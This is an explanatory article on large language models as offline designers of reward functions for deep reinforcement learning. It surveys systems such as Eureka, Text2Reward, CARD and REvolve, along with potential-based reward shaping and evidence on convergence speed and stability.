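# Large language models as offline reward designers for deep reinforcement learning: how they work and the evidence on convergence and stability

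## Reward functions, hand-written heuristics and the offline designer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Engineers use the method for robots, vehicles, communication networks and games, but someone must first write the reward. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have given that job to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can turn a plain English description into program code. Whether this is a good idea depends on whether agents learn faster and more steadily from such rewards and whether the rewards capture what the designer wanted.

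### Agent, environment, policy and return

In the Lift task from the simulation library robosuite, a robot arm has to lift a small cube off a table. Twenty times a second, the agent reads the state (where the arm and the cube are) and sends the arm a movement command, called an action. The simulated arm, table and cube make up the environment. After 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time, the episode ends and a new one begins. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule.

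After each step the reward function, an ordinary piece of code, gives the agent a number. Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward. Cai, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks*, write it as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight future rewards get. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (five seconds, for the arm) counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.8 it counts for almost nothing, so the movements that lead up to a lift go almost unrewarded.

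### The reward design problem

The owner of the arm wants it to lift cubes. The task score measures this directly, for example as the share of episodes that end with the cube in the air. The reward is only a means to that goal, and it can be a poor one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent scored about 20% higher than human players without finishing the race.

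Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, which presents a system that has a language model propose, test and revise reward code, take over a formal statement of the problem from work by Singh and colleagues in 2010. It has four parts: a model of the world (states, actions and the rules that link them), a set of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A that turns a reward function R into a trained policy A(R), and a task score F that grades any policy. The designer's job is then to

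choose R to maximise E[F(A(R))],

where E stands for the average over the randomness of training.

The formula explains much of the difficulty. F grades only finished policies, so the designer must complete a whole training run to learn how good one reward function is, and the grade doesn't show which line of the code to change. The grade also depends on the training algorithm, A. A reward function may work well with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most studies of generated rewards, and badly with another.

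For the cube, one can try training directly on F with robosuite's sparse reward, which is 2.25 while the cube is off the table and zero otherwise. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random and hardly ever lifts anything, so the reward hardly ever distinguishes a better movement from a worse one. The dense version therefore gives up to 1 for bringing the gripper close to the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping.

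### Why hand-written rewards are a bottleneck

Most hand-written rewards are heuristics that add up weighted terms their designers thought would help. The task does not determine the weights or the form of the terms, as three reasonable rewards for lifting a cube show. In robosuite's dense reward, lifting is worth as much as perfect reaching. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* gives reaching a weight of 1.5 and lifting a weight of 30. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation* has a lifting term that grows with the height of the cube instead of switching on at a threshold.

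A reward function is harder to design when its terms conflict. A wireless network, for example, should carry a lot of data with little delay and low energy use. Cai and colleagues point out that a poor trade-off among such aims can lead the agent to maximise one at the expense of the rest, and can also slow its learning.

Shaping has a less visible cost. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, warn that it can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, because the shaped reward ranks policies in a different order. The designer sees the faster learning and misses the lower ceiling. They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving and found clear shaping in 13. For nine reward functions they could calculate the return of two imaginary drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never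 leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The two that passed still set a very low bar for safety: none of the nine demanded safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the trained car behaved acceptably.

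*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise and rewards that match the designer's intent. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, go further and treat any written reward as only evidence of what its author wants, drawn from the few situations the author had in mind.

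### What happens when experts use trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then tested this practice in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

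The team took 5,196 such functions, trained ten agents under each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the functions by task score. Then they changed one training setting and ranked them again. The two rankings barely agreed, so a reward function that did well under one setting did not reliably do well under another. Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12 for every change of discount factor (γ) or learning rate. One reward function produced a total task score of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 over training at γ = 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

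Changing the algorithm disrupted the rankings to a similar degree. The rankings of 107 reward functions written by human experts had a tau of −0.04 between PPO and DDQN (a deep version of Q-learning). The highest value for any pair of algorithms was 0.25, between PPO and its relative A2C. For both PPO and A2C, the best reward was the task score with no shaping.

In the human half of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to pick a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The results are sobering:

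- 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid.
- 97% shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the sparse one.
- Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. That is, an earlier reward of theirs clearly beat the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms.

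The overfitting test is lenient, since one win under one algorithm is enough. The 53% figure is harder to dismiss. Booth and colleagues attribute it to a habit of 83% of participants, who rated how good each situation is and forgot that the agent adds up the ratings. One participant gave seemingly sensible partial credit of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink for the rest of the episode.

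This is one toy domain, and the sample included seven undergraduates. But the participants had to choose only four numbers, and a reward function for a robot hand has many more.

A language-model system that writes a reward, trains a policy, checks the score and rewrites the reward is also doing trial and error, only faster, and it can overfit to its training set-up in the same way. Ma and colleagues, for example, tested all final rewards with PPO settings tuned for the benchmark's hand-written rewards, which favours the hand-written rewards. But their search also selected its own rewards by how well they trained, so a win under one set-up is weak evidence of a win under another. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the true task and once as a tunable aid to learning.

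### What "offline" means

An offline reward designer is a language model that writes reward code before training or revises it between training runs. It plays no part while the agent learns or acts. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) uses "offline" in this sense, to describe help at design time.

Alternatively, the model can compute the reward itself. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, call this an implicit reward model, as opposed to an explicit one written as code. For the cube, a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) could compare each camera frame with the sentence "the arm is holding the cube in the air" and return the similarity as the reward. This removes the need to work out coordinates and distances, but an engineer can't inspect and correct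 the reward line by line, as they could with a Python function.

"Offline" has a separate meaning in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and never tries its own actions, which makes sense where experiments are dangerous. Whether the reward designer is offline doesn't depend on whether the learner is. *medR* (2026), a study of rewards for clinical decisions, works from fixed records and compares both kinds of language-model reward on them. In one variant, the model reads a patient's whole course of treatment, including whether the patient survived, and spreads +15 or −15 points over the steps it judges decisive. In the other, it writes a Python reward function in a single pass. *PROF* (2025) also generates reward code for agents that learn from recorded data, and notes that earlier systems of this kind, which were offline designers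 too, mainly served online agents, which learn by live interaction.

Keeping the model out of the training loop saves a lot of time and money. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) estimates that a single call to GPT-4 takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs $0.01 to $0.10, while a simple reward function runs in microseconds. At one call per step, training the arm for a million steps, a modest run, would cost $10,000 to $100,000 and take between 12 and 116 days if the calls were made one after another. Asking for 80 candidate rewards, the number in one full Eureka search, would cost $0.80 to $8. Cheaper models would lower the cost of calling the model at every step, and parallel calls would shorten the run, but the cost would still grow with the number of training steps, while the cost of the Eureka search would not.

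Offline reward design has two drawbacks. Each candidate reward needs its own training run to determine its task score, which shifts the computational burden from the language model to the simulator. A reward fixed in advance also cannot respond to unexpected conditions. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a review of systems for teams of agents, notes that designs that consult the model only before or during training avoid the delay and cost of calling it at each decision, but lose the ability to adapt once the agents are deployed.

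### Measuring convergence speed and stability

Convergence speed is the number of environment steps or episodes an agent needs to reach a fixed task score. Plots of return against training steps don't show which of two reward functions leads to faster convergence, because each function defines return differently.

The table compares the undiscounted returns of two policies under three of the rewards above. The first policy grips the cube immediately and never lifts it. The second fumbles for 600 steps, receiving on average a fifth of the full reaching reward, then lifts the cube and holds it up for the last 400. The MotrixLab column counts only the reaching and lifting terms.

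| Policy | robosuite, sparse | robosuite, dense | MotrixLab | Cube in the air at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grips, never lifts | 0 | 1,250 | 1,500 | No |
| Fumbles, then lifts | 900 | 1,020 | 12,780 | Yes |

The same lift earns 1,020 under one dense reward and 12,780 under another, so the height of a return curve depends on the units the designer chose. Robosuite's dense reward also gives a higher return to the policy that fails than to the one that succeeds. A return curve that rises early and flattens out shows that the agent has learned to collect that reward, but not necessarily to lift the object. Comparing two rewards requires evaluating both sets of policies with the same task score throughout training.

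Return under the training reward is still worth recording because it helps explain a low task score. If the return is high when the task score is low, the reward is at fault, but if both are low, the problem may be the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues advise reporting the true and shaped returns side by side.

Even when studies use a common task score, they measure different things. Booth and colleagues add up the score over the whole of training, so early learning and a high final level both raise the total. Ma and colleagues save the policy at ten points during training, take the best of the ten, and average over five PPO runs. This is a fair measure of what a reward can achieve, but it doesn't show how quickly the policy learned or whether performance collapsed after the best point.

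Such a collapse is a failure of stability within a training run. Results can also be unstable between random seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness of each run, so the same reward can succeed with one seed and fail with the next. Language models add a source of variation that a single hand-written reward does not have, because the same request can produce different code each time. Stability between these generated rewards is often poor. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails, so a user needs several attempts to find a good one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows eight rewards generated in one round on a simulated button-pressing task. All eight ran without error, but the policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never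 succeeded. Because each reward was used in only one training run, these results can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the seed.

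## How a language model writes, tests and revises a reward function

Systems that automate trial-and-error reward design differ mainly in what information they give the language model and in who or what judges which reward is better.

### The loop in outline

With K candidate rewards per round and N rounds, the basic procedure looks like this:

```
prompt = task description + variables the reward may use
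repeat N times:
    ask the language model for K reward functions
    check each one; repair or drop those that fail
    for each remaining candidate:
        train a policy on it
        evaluate the policy and log each term of the reward
    best = the candidate whose policy did best
    prompt = prompt + code of best + feedback on best
return the best reward found in any round
```

The language model's weights never change. Any improvement in its later reward functions comes from the prompt, which now contains an earlier reward function and a report on how it performed.

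Eureka uses 16 candidate reward functions in each of five rounds. Because a search can get stuck, it runs five separate searches per task, each from scratch, which requires as many as 400 training runs before the final evaluation.

### What the model reads

A reward function can only use quantities that the simulator exposes, so the model has to know what they are. Ma and colleagues give it the environment's source code, which a script has cut down to the parts that define states and actions, leaving out any existing reward. The other instructions are generic. The model must return the total reward and a dictionary of its separate terms, and it may not invent variables. The prompt also suggests squashing terms into a fixed range with functions such as the exponential.

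*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the source code with a compact summary written as Python classes. These describe, for example, a robot with a gripper position, a cube with a position and a velocity, and a function that checks for a grasp. The summary works for many tasks, but an expert has to write it. The prompt also includes a list of the usual terms in a manipulation reward, such as the distance from gripper to object and a penalty on large actions, and a recommendation to use rewards that proceed in stages.

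Xie and colleagues sometimes add a worked example, which is the stored reward for the most similar task in a library. They exclude the expert's reward for the task at hand so that the model can't copy it, but their published samples suggest that it copied values from a similar task instead. In ManiSkill2, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, the expert reward for Lift Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp. The expert reward for Pick Cube, where the arm must carry the cube to a given point, gives 5 and 1. The model's rewards have these values swapped, with 2.25 and 0.25 for Pick Cube and 5 and 1 for Lift Cube.

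The generated Pick Cube reward beat the expert's. Xie and colleagues take the difference between its weights and the expert's as a sign that language models can tune parameters, but the weights more likely came from another expert.

### Checks before training

Checking a reward function's code takes far less compute than training an agent with it. The experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* use a typical set of checks. The code must parse, define a function with the right inputs, run for one simulation step and return finite numbers, all within 60 seconds.

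Systems handle reward code that fails to run in different ways. Ma and colleagues generate many candidates at once. Even if half of all candidates crashed, independently of one another, a batch of 16 would contain no working reward only once in 65,536 rounds. Xie and colleagues send the error message back to the model until the code runs, which cut their error rate from 10% to almost zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, discard the code and ask for a new version, because a model that repairs an error may also change the logic of the reward. In their tests, 48% of first attempts by Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues' system, failed to run, against 17% of Eureka's rewards and 12% of their own, so the error rate depends heavily on the set-up.

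Code that runs can still be useless as a reward. The system that Sun and colleagues built, CARD, therefore adds a test of the reward's content. CARD writes one reward per round and stores episodes from earlier policies, along with whether each one succeeded. Before it trains on a revised reward, it works out what the stored episodes would have earned under that reward. Ideally, every success should earn more than every failure:

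lowest average reward among successes > highest average reward among failures

CARD accepts a reward function that orders the episodes with more than 80% accuracy. If the reward function fails, CARD skips training and gives the model the result and two of the episodes as feedback.

The test takes almost no compute, but the first reward always needs a training run, and the test has nothing to compare until some policy has succeeded. Episode length can also distort the comparison. Many simulators end an episode at success, so failures last longer and can accumulate more reward. Sun and colleagues therefore compare averages per step, but their printed formula also discounts later rewards before averaging, so episode length still affects the result. For example, a reward of 1 at every step is useless, but with γ = 0.99 a success after 100 steps averages 0.63 and a failure of 500 steps averages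 0.20, so the reward passes. An equally useless reward of −1 at every step fails.

On a door-unlocking task, CARD's first reward contained two terms, for orientation and rotation, that the model had left at zero with a comment that they were not implemented. After feedback from one training run, the model filled in the rotation term, deleted the orientation term and changed the weights, but success did not improve. In the next revision it dropped the rotation term, cut the distance penalty to a tenth of its original weight and added a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal with the gripper partly closed, after which success rose sharply.

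### A cube reward before and after feedback

The function below is a shortened version of the reward that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues' Lift Cube task when it had no example to follow. The task is to pick up the cube and raise it by 0.2 metres. This version adds a dictionary of terms in Eureka's format.

```python
def reward(gripper, cube, grasped, action):
    height = cube[2]                    # centre of the cube, in metres
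    reach  = -0.4 * distance(gripper, cube)
    grasp  =  0.2 * grasped             # grasped is 1 or 0
    lift   = -0.4 * abs(height - 0.20)
    if height >= 0.20:
        lift += 0.1 * (height - 0.20)
    effort = -0.01 * size(action)
    terms  = {"reach": reach, "grasp": grasp,
              "lift": lift, "effort": effort}
    return sum(terms.values()), terms
```

The code contains a subtle mistake in the lift term, which peaks when the cube's centre is 0.20 metres high. The cube is 4 centimetres wide, so its centre starts at 0.02 metres and has to reach 0.22, where the benchmark counts a success if the arm is still. Ignoring effort, the arm earns 0.128 per step for gripping the cube on the table, 0.200 for holding it at 0.20 metres, and 0.194 for completing the task. The best policy under this reward therefore stops two centimetres short, although the difference in reward is so small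 that a trained arm may still overshoot and succeed some of the time.

After training, Eureka would send the model a report on each term at several points in the run. With invented numbers, averaged per step, it might look like this:

```
success rate    0.00    0.00    0.03    0.05    0.02
reach          -0.12   -0.04   -0.01   -0.01    0.00
grasp           0.00    0.05    0.16    0.18    0.19
lift           -0.07   -0.07   -0.04   -0.01   -0.01
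effort         -0.02   -0.02   -0.01   -0.01   -0.01
```

Ma and colleagues call this report reward reflection. From the success rate alone, the model could tell that the reward had failed but not why. The other rows show that the arm reaches, grips and lifts almost as well as the reward allows, so the fault must lie in what the reward counts as lifted. A good revision would replace the lift term and add a bonus for success:

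```python
    lift    = grasped * clip((height - 0.02) / 0.20, 0, 1)
    success = 5.0 * (height >= 0.22 and arm_is_still)
```

Gripping the cube on the table now earns 0.2 per step, and completing the task earns 6.2. A less careful revision that only multiplied the weight of the small lift term by ten would reward the arm more strongly for stopping at 0.20 metres.

Eureka's prompt includes rules of thumb for reading the report. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes during training, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a term is much larger than the others, the model should scale it down.

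These rules help with terms that don't work, but they can miss a term that works differently from its name. Ma and colleagues illustrate Eureka's edits with a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The model raised one constant from 20 to 30, gave the distance term a new formula and added an "angular velocity penalty", presumably to discourage fast spinning. Above a speed of 0.5, the penalty is proportional to exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), so it is largest just above the threshold and almost disappears at high speed. Finding this mismatch is easy but requires someone to read the code.

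### One real round: pressing a button

The eight button-pressing rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* come from an actual round of Eureka, which usually generates 16 per round. The task came from Meta-World, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. PPO trained one policy on each reward for a million steps, or 2,000 full-length episodes. The task score was the share of test episodes in which the simulator registered a success on at least one step, and it ranged from 0% to 89% across the eight policies.

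The best reward (A) and the worst (H) came from the same prompt and passed the same checks, so only training showed the difference between them.

Eureka kept A and discarded the other seven, so the model could not learn from their failures. It then gave the model a record of how the values of A's terms, including those for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it, had changed during training. The model used this record to write a revised version, A′. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses the revision to illustrate that later rounds mainly adjust the weights and seldom change the structure, because most generated rewards are weighted sums.

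The round trained each policy for one million steps and used eight million in total, so a search of five such rounds uses 40 million. Some systems save steps by reusing trained policies. ROSKA starts each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one. LaRes trains a group of agents side by side on different rewards and lets them share their experience. It also has the language model periodically rewrite the weaker rewards during training, so it is not strictly offline. Reuse makes the results harder to interpret, because a policy that can already reach the button may do well under a reward that could not have taught it to do so.

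Eureka starts each round from the best reward function of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. One unlucky round can therefore set the search back, although Eureka outputs the best reward function from all rounds at the end.

### Keeping more than one reward in play

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, argue that keeping only the best reward discards useful material from the others and makes the search settle too early. Their system keeps several separate groups of rewards, called islands. To produce a new reward, it picks a group and then one or two parents from it, favoring those that have scored well. GPT-4 either changes one term of a single parent or combines the best terms of two. The new reward joins the group only if it scores at least as well as the group's average, and rewards occasionally move between groups. The number of candidates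 per round can stay the same as in Eureka, so the method need not use more training runs.

REvolve gets its scores from people, who watch pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one. The Elo system, also used in chess, turns these choices into ratings by transferring points from the loser of each comparison to the winner, with a larger transfer if the win was unexpected. The judges also tick boxes for what they liked and disliked, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the reward function.

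Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward. They arrange them in a tree, in which the children of a reward are revisions of it, and use Monte Carlo tree search to decide which one to revise next. The search starts at the root and at each fork follows the child with the highest value of

q + λ · ( √(2 · ln(P + 1) / n) + v )

Here q is the task score of the child and its descendants, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The search has visited the child n times and its parent P times, so the square root is large for branches it has rarely visited. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

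Suppose the search has visited a parent nine times. One child has q = 0.9 after eight visits, and the other has q = 0.6 after one. Ignoring v, their values at λ = 0.5 are 1.28 and 1.67, so the search chooses the less-visited child. At λ = 0.1 the values are 0.98 and 0.81, so it chooses the child with the higher q.

The last term, v, is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. Gao and colleagues add it because on hard tasks the first rewards all score close to zero, so q can't be used to tell them apart. But the estimate relies on the model's intuition about rewards, and experiments by Booth and colleagues give reason to doubt such intuition, at least in people.

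After the search picks a reward, RF-Agent asks the language model to revise it in one of five ways: change its structure, change its weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the search tree, reason about the chain of revisions that led to it, or write a deliberately different reward.

A more recent system, *R²E* (2026), gives the language model three roles, Explorer, Guardian and Evolver, to combine broad search with cautious refinement. It also keeps the best rewards from all rounds in a shared pool, so a bad round can't erase them. Two open problems are how to learn from failed rewards as well as successful ones, and when to stop the search.

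### Tuning the weights separately

A language model can guess which terms a reward for picking up a cube needs, because its training text includes many descriptions of picking things up. That text is little help in choosing numerical values, such as whether a grasp should earn 0.2 or 0.25, so two systems use other methods to set them.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R\**, separate the structure of the reward from its parameters. To set the parameters, the language model writes small programs, called critics, that compare two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. The system then adjusts the numbers in the reward until it ranks the stretches as the critics do. For this it uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that stretch a beats stretch b is

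1 / (1 + e^(R(b) − R(a)))

where R is the total reward of a stretch. The fit makes the critics' choices as probable as possible. R\* also creates a quarter of each batch without calling the language model at all, by inserting a term from one stored reward into another.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes URDP, a system that sets the reward weights by Bayesian optimisation. URDP trains a policy with one set of weights and records the result. It uses all the results so far to build a statistical model of how performance depends on the weights, then tries the set with the largest expected improvement. This requires a training run for every set, whereas fitting the weights to critics requires no new runs. However, it measures the weights' actual effect, so it doesn't pass on critics' mistakes as fitting to them does.

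To reduce that burden, URDP screens rewards before training. It samples several rewards from the model and counts how often each term recurs. A term's uncertainty is the share of rewards that lack it, so a reaching term that appears in 15 of 16 rewards has an uncertainty of 1/16. URDP then drops rewards that only repeat the terms of others.

Yang and colleagues take agreement among the model's answers as a sign of reliability, but a mistake that the model makes every time would also look certain. They also write that rewards with unusual terms get more rounds of weight tuning because these rewards may contain something new. But their printed algorithm divides the number of rounds by the uncertainty, which gives those rewards fewer.

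### Comments from people and vision-language models

A person can notice faults in a trained policy that don't show up in the numbers. In the interactive version of Text2Reward, a person watches a video of the policy, looks at the learning curve and writes a comment in plain English, without needing to see the code. One test instruction was to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, without specifying which way up, and the first policy got this wrong. After a comment about the robot's torso, the language model wrote a reward that fixed the problem.

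Such comments take little effort to write, but each one comes after a full training run. They also help more when the first draft is decent. On a cube-stacking task, Xie and colleagues found that feedback improved rewards written without an example less than rewards written with one. They wrote the comments themselves, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for ordinary users. Ma and colleagues also used comments with Eureka, replacing its automatic report with a person's remarks to teach a simulated humanoid to run more steadily.

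*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reward Design Agent (RDA), which uses a vision-language model to view the robot's behavior. In one task, a humanoid robot had to deliver a package. With the reward Eureka found, the robot got the package to its destination by throwing it. A table of reward terms may not distinguish a throw from a gentle push.

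RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package, standing behind it, touching it and pushing it to the target. The model then writes rewards with one term per subtask. After a policy is trained on each reward, the model uses several videos of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explain the score in words. RDA selects the reward whose policy has the highest average score. The model then revises the reward using a summary of recurring failures, such as "keeps throwing the package", and may also rewrite the subtasks.

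Robots that fail in importantly different ways can have the same average score. One that does everything except deliver the package could score 1, 1, 1 and 0, while one that delivers it by throwing it could score 1, 1, 0 and 1, and both would average 0.75. The written explanations would show the difference, but they influence only the revision, and the choice of winner depends on the average.

### Which methods see the task score

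All these systems need a simulator and a description of the task. They also assume that the simulator exposes the relevant quantities, such as the exact position of the cube. Their other requirements differ, most of all in whether the search can use the task score.

| Method | What decides which reward survives | Task score used in the search? | What else the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Highest task score | Yes | Environment code and a task score |
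| RF-Agent | Tree search guided by the task score | Yes | Code for the observations and a task score |
| R\* | Highest task score | Yes | A task score |
| URDP | Best performance after weight tuning | Yes | A measure of performance |
| CARD | No ranking; a reward must pass the episode test | Yes, as feedback and to label episodes | An environment summary and a test for success |
| REvolve | People's preferences between videos | No | People to compare videos |
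| Text2Reward, interactive | No ranking; a person comments on each result | No | An expert's summary of the environment and a person to comment |
| RDA | Scores from a vision-language model | No | Videos that show what matters |

Hazra and colleagues argue that methods that depend on a task score are circular, because anyone who could write a good score for a task could just as easily write a good reward. The argument is persuasive for driving, their main example, because nobody has a formula for good driving. But it is wrong for lifting a cube, where one line of code can test whether the cube is in the air, yet an agent can hardly learn from that test alone.

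The Eureka experiments include both kinds of task. For a robot that opens a cabinet, the score depends only on whether the opening exceeds a threshold. For a quadcopter that must hover at a fixed point, the score is the negative distance to that point, which is already close to a usable dense reward.

A task score can also correct a bad description. Ma and colleagues took their task descriptions from the benchmarks' files where they could. In the description for one task, DoorOpenInward, the goal is to close an open door. But the task's score counts a success when a distance between the door handles exceeds 0.5, as one would expect of an open door. A search that uses the score can reveal this error, while a search guided by a person or a vision-language model that relies on the description would reward closing the door.

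The drawback is that such a search optimizes the score even where the score is wrong or incomplete, as when the thrown package counted as a success.

A method's classification depends on which version is used. REvolve, for example, has an automated variant in which a formula for the task score replaces the human judges. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses this variant in its experiments. Results from this variant show how well REvolve's search works when a score is available, but they provide little evidence about the quality of its human feedback.

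## What theory says about convergence and stability

The search systems described above evaluate a reward function by training a policy on it. Theory can show before any training which added rewards are certain to leave the best policy unchanged, but it is less useful for predicting how fast the agent will learn.

### Why intermediate rewards can speed learning

Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, with four actions to choose from each time, and the only reward comes at the end. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts. If each correct action earned a small reward and the agent could retry after a mistake, it would need about four tries per action, or 40 in total.

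Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms on sparse rewards, with five runs per task. Some runs reached the goal by luck and soon learned the best policy, while many never reached it and earned no reward. Sparse rewards can therefore slow learning and make results unstable between seeds, and a dense signal could help with both.

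But an added reward can distract the agent. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and earns extra reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may earn the most reward by riding in circles.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. On each move from s to s′, the agent receives the task's own reward plus

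F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Progress usually earns something and retreat costs something. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent can't influence its starting state s₀. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even if the potential is poorly chosen.

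Robosuite's dense reward for lifting a cube gave 1,250 to the arm that never lifted the cube and 1,020 to the one that did. If the same terms served as a potential on top of the sparse reward, the returns would be 0 and 900, plus the same constant in both cases.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

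Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, even if it ends only because time runs out. Otherwise, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) remains in the shaped return. With γ = 0.99, this term is less than 1% of the final potential after 500 steps but about 90% after ten, so the rule matters most when an episode can end early, such as when a robot falls over.

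The guarantee also does not correct flaws in the task's own reward. If that reward ignores rough handling, the best policy can handle things roughly with or without shaping. A penalty on large actions would discourage this, but it is not potential-based shaping, because a potential depends only on states. Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HARNESSMDP* that a bonus for a particular action can change which policy is best.

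### What a small bonus per step is worth

Suppose that reaching a goal pays 1 and ends the episode, and that a designer adds 0.02 for every step on which a robot grips the object. With γ = 0.99, an agent that grips forever earns

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

This is twice what the goal is worth. If we replace the bonus with a potential of 0.5 for gripping and zero at the start and the end, the agent gains 0.495 once for taking hold of the object and loses 0.005 on every further step of holding it. An agent that never finishes gradually loses the 0.495 it gained.

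The table gives the total return of an agent that grips for a number of steps and reaches the goal on the next one.

| Steps before reaching the goal | Goal reward only | With 0.02 per step | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| Never reaches it | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The agent does better the longer it waits whenever the bonus is larger than (1 − γ) times the goal reward. For a goal reward of 1, that threshold is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.2 at γ = 0.8. A bonus of 0.02 is therefore harmless at γ = 0.8, but at γ = 0.99 it makes the agent better off never reaching the goal. Booth and colleagues measured this kind of sensitivity to γ.

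The problem also depends on success ending the episode. If episodes have a fixed length and the finished state gives the most reward per step, as in the revised cube reward shown earlier, the agent gets more total reward by finishing early.

Language models left to write rewards freely usually produce the accumulating kind. GPT-4's first cube reward paid 0.128 for every step of gripping the cube on the table, and nothing in the code subtracted the score of the previous state. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, point out that rewards from Text2Reward and Eureka carry no guarantee for this reason. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about its own generated rewards. It adds that a one-time bonus for a milestone can't pile up but can still change which behaviour earns most. A reward without the guarantee may still be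 a good one, but the designer has to find out by training on it. (In experiments described later, an agent did learn to collect step bonuses.)

### The effect on learning speed

Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. After action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value in s′. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s.

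Given the same experience, the first learner corrects Q(s, a) in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

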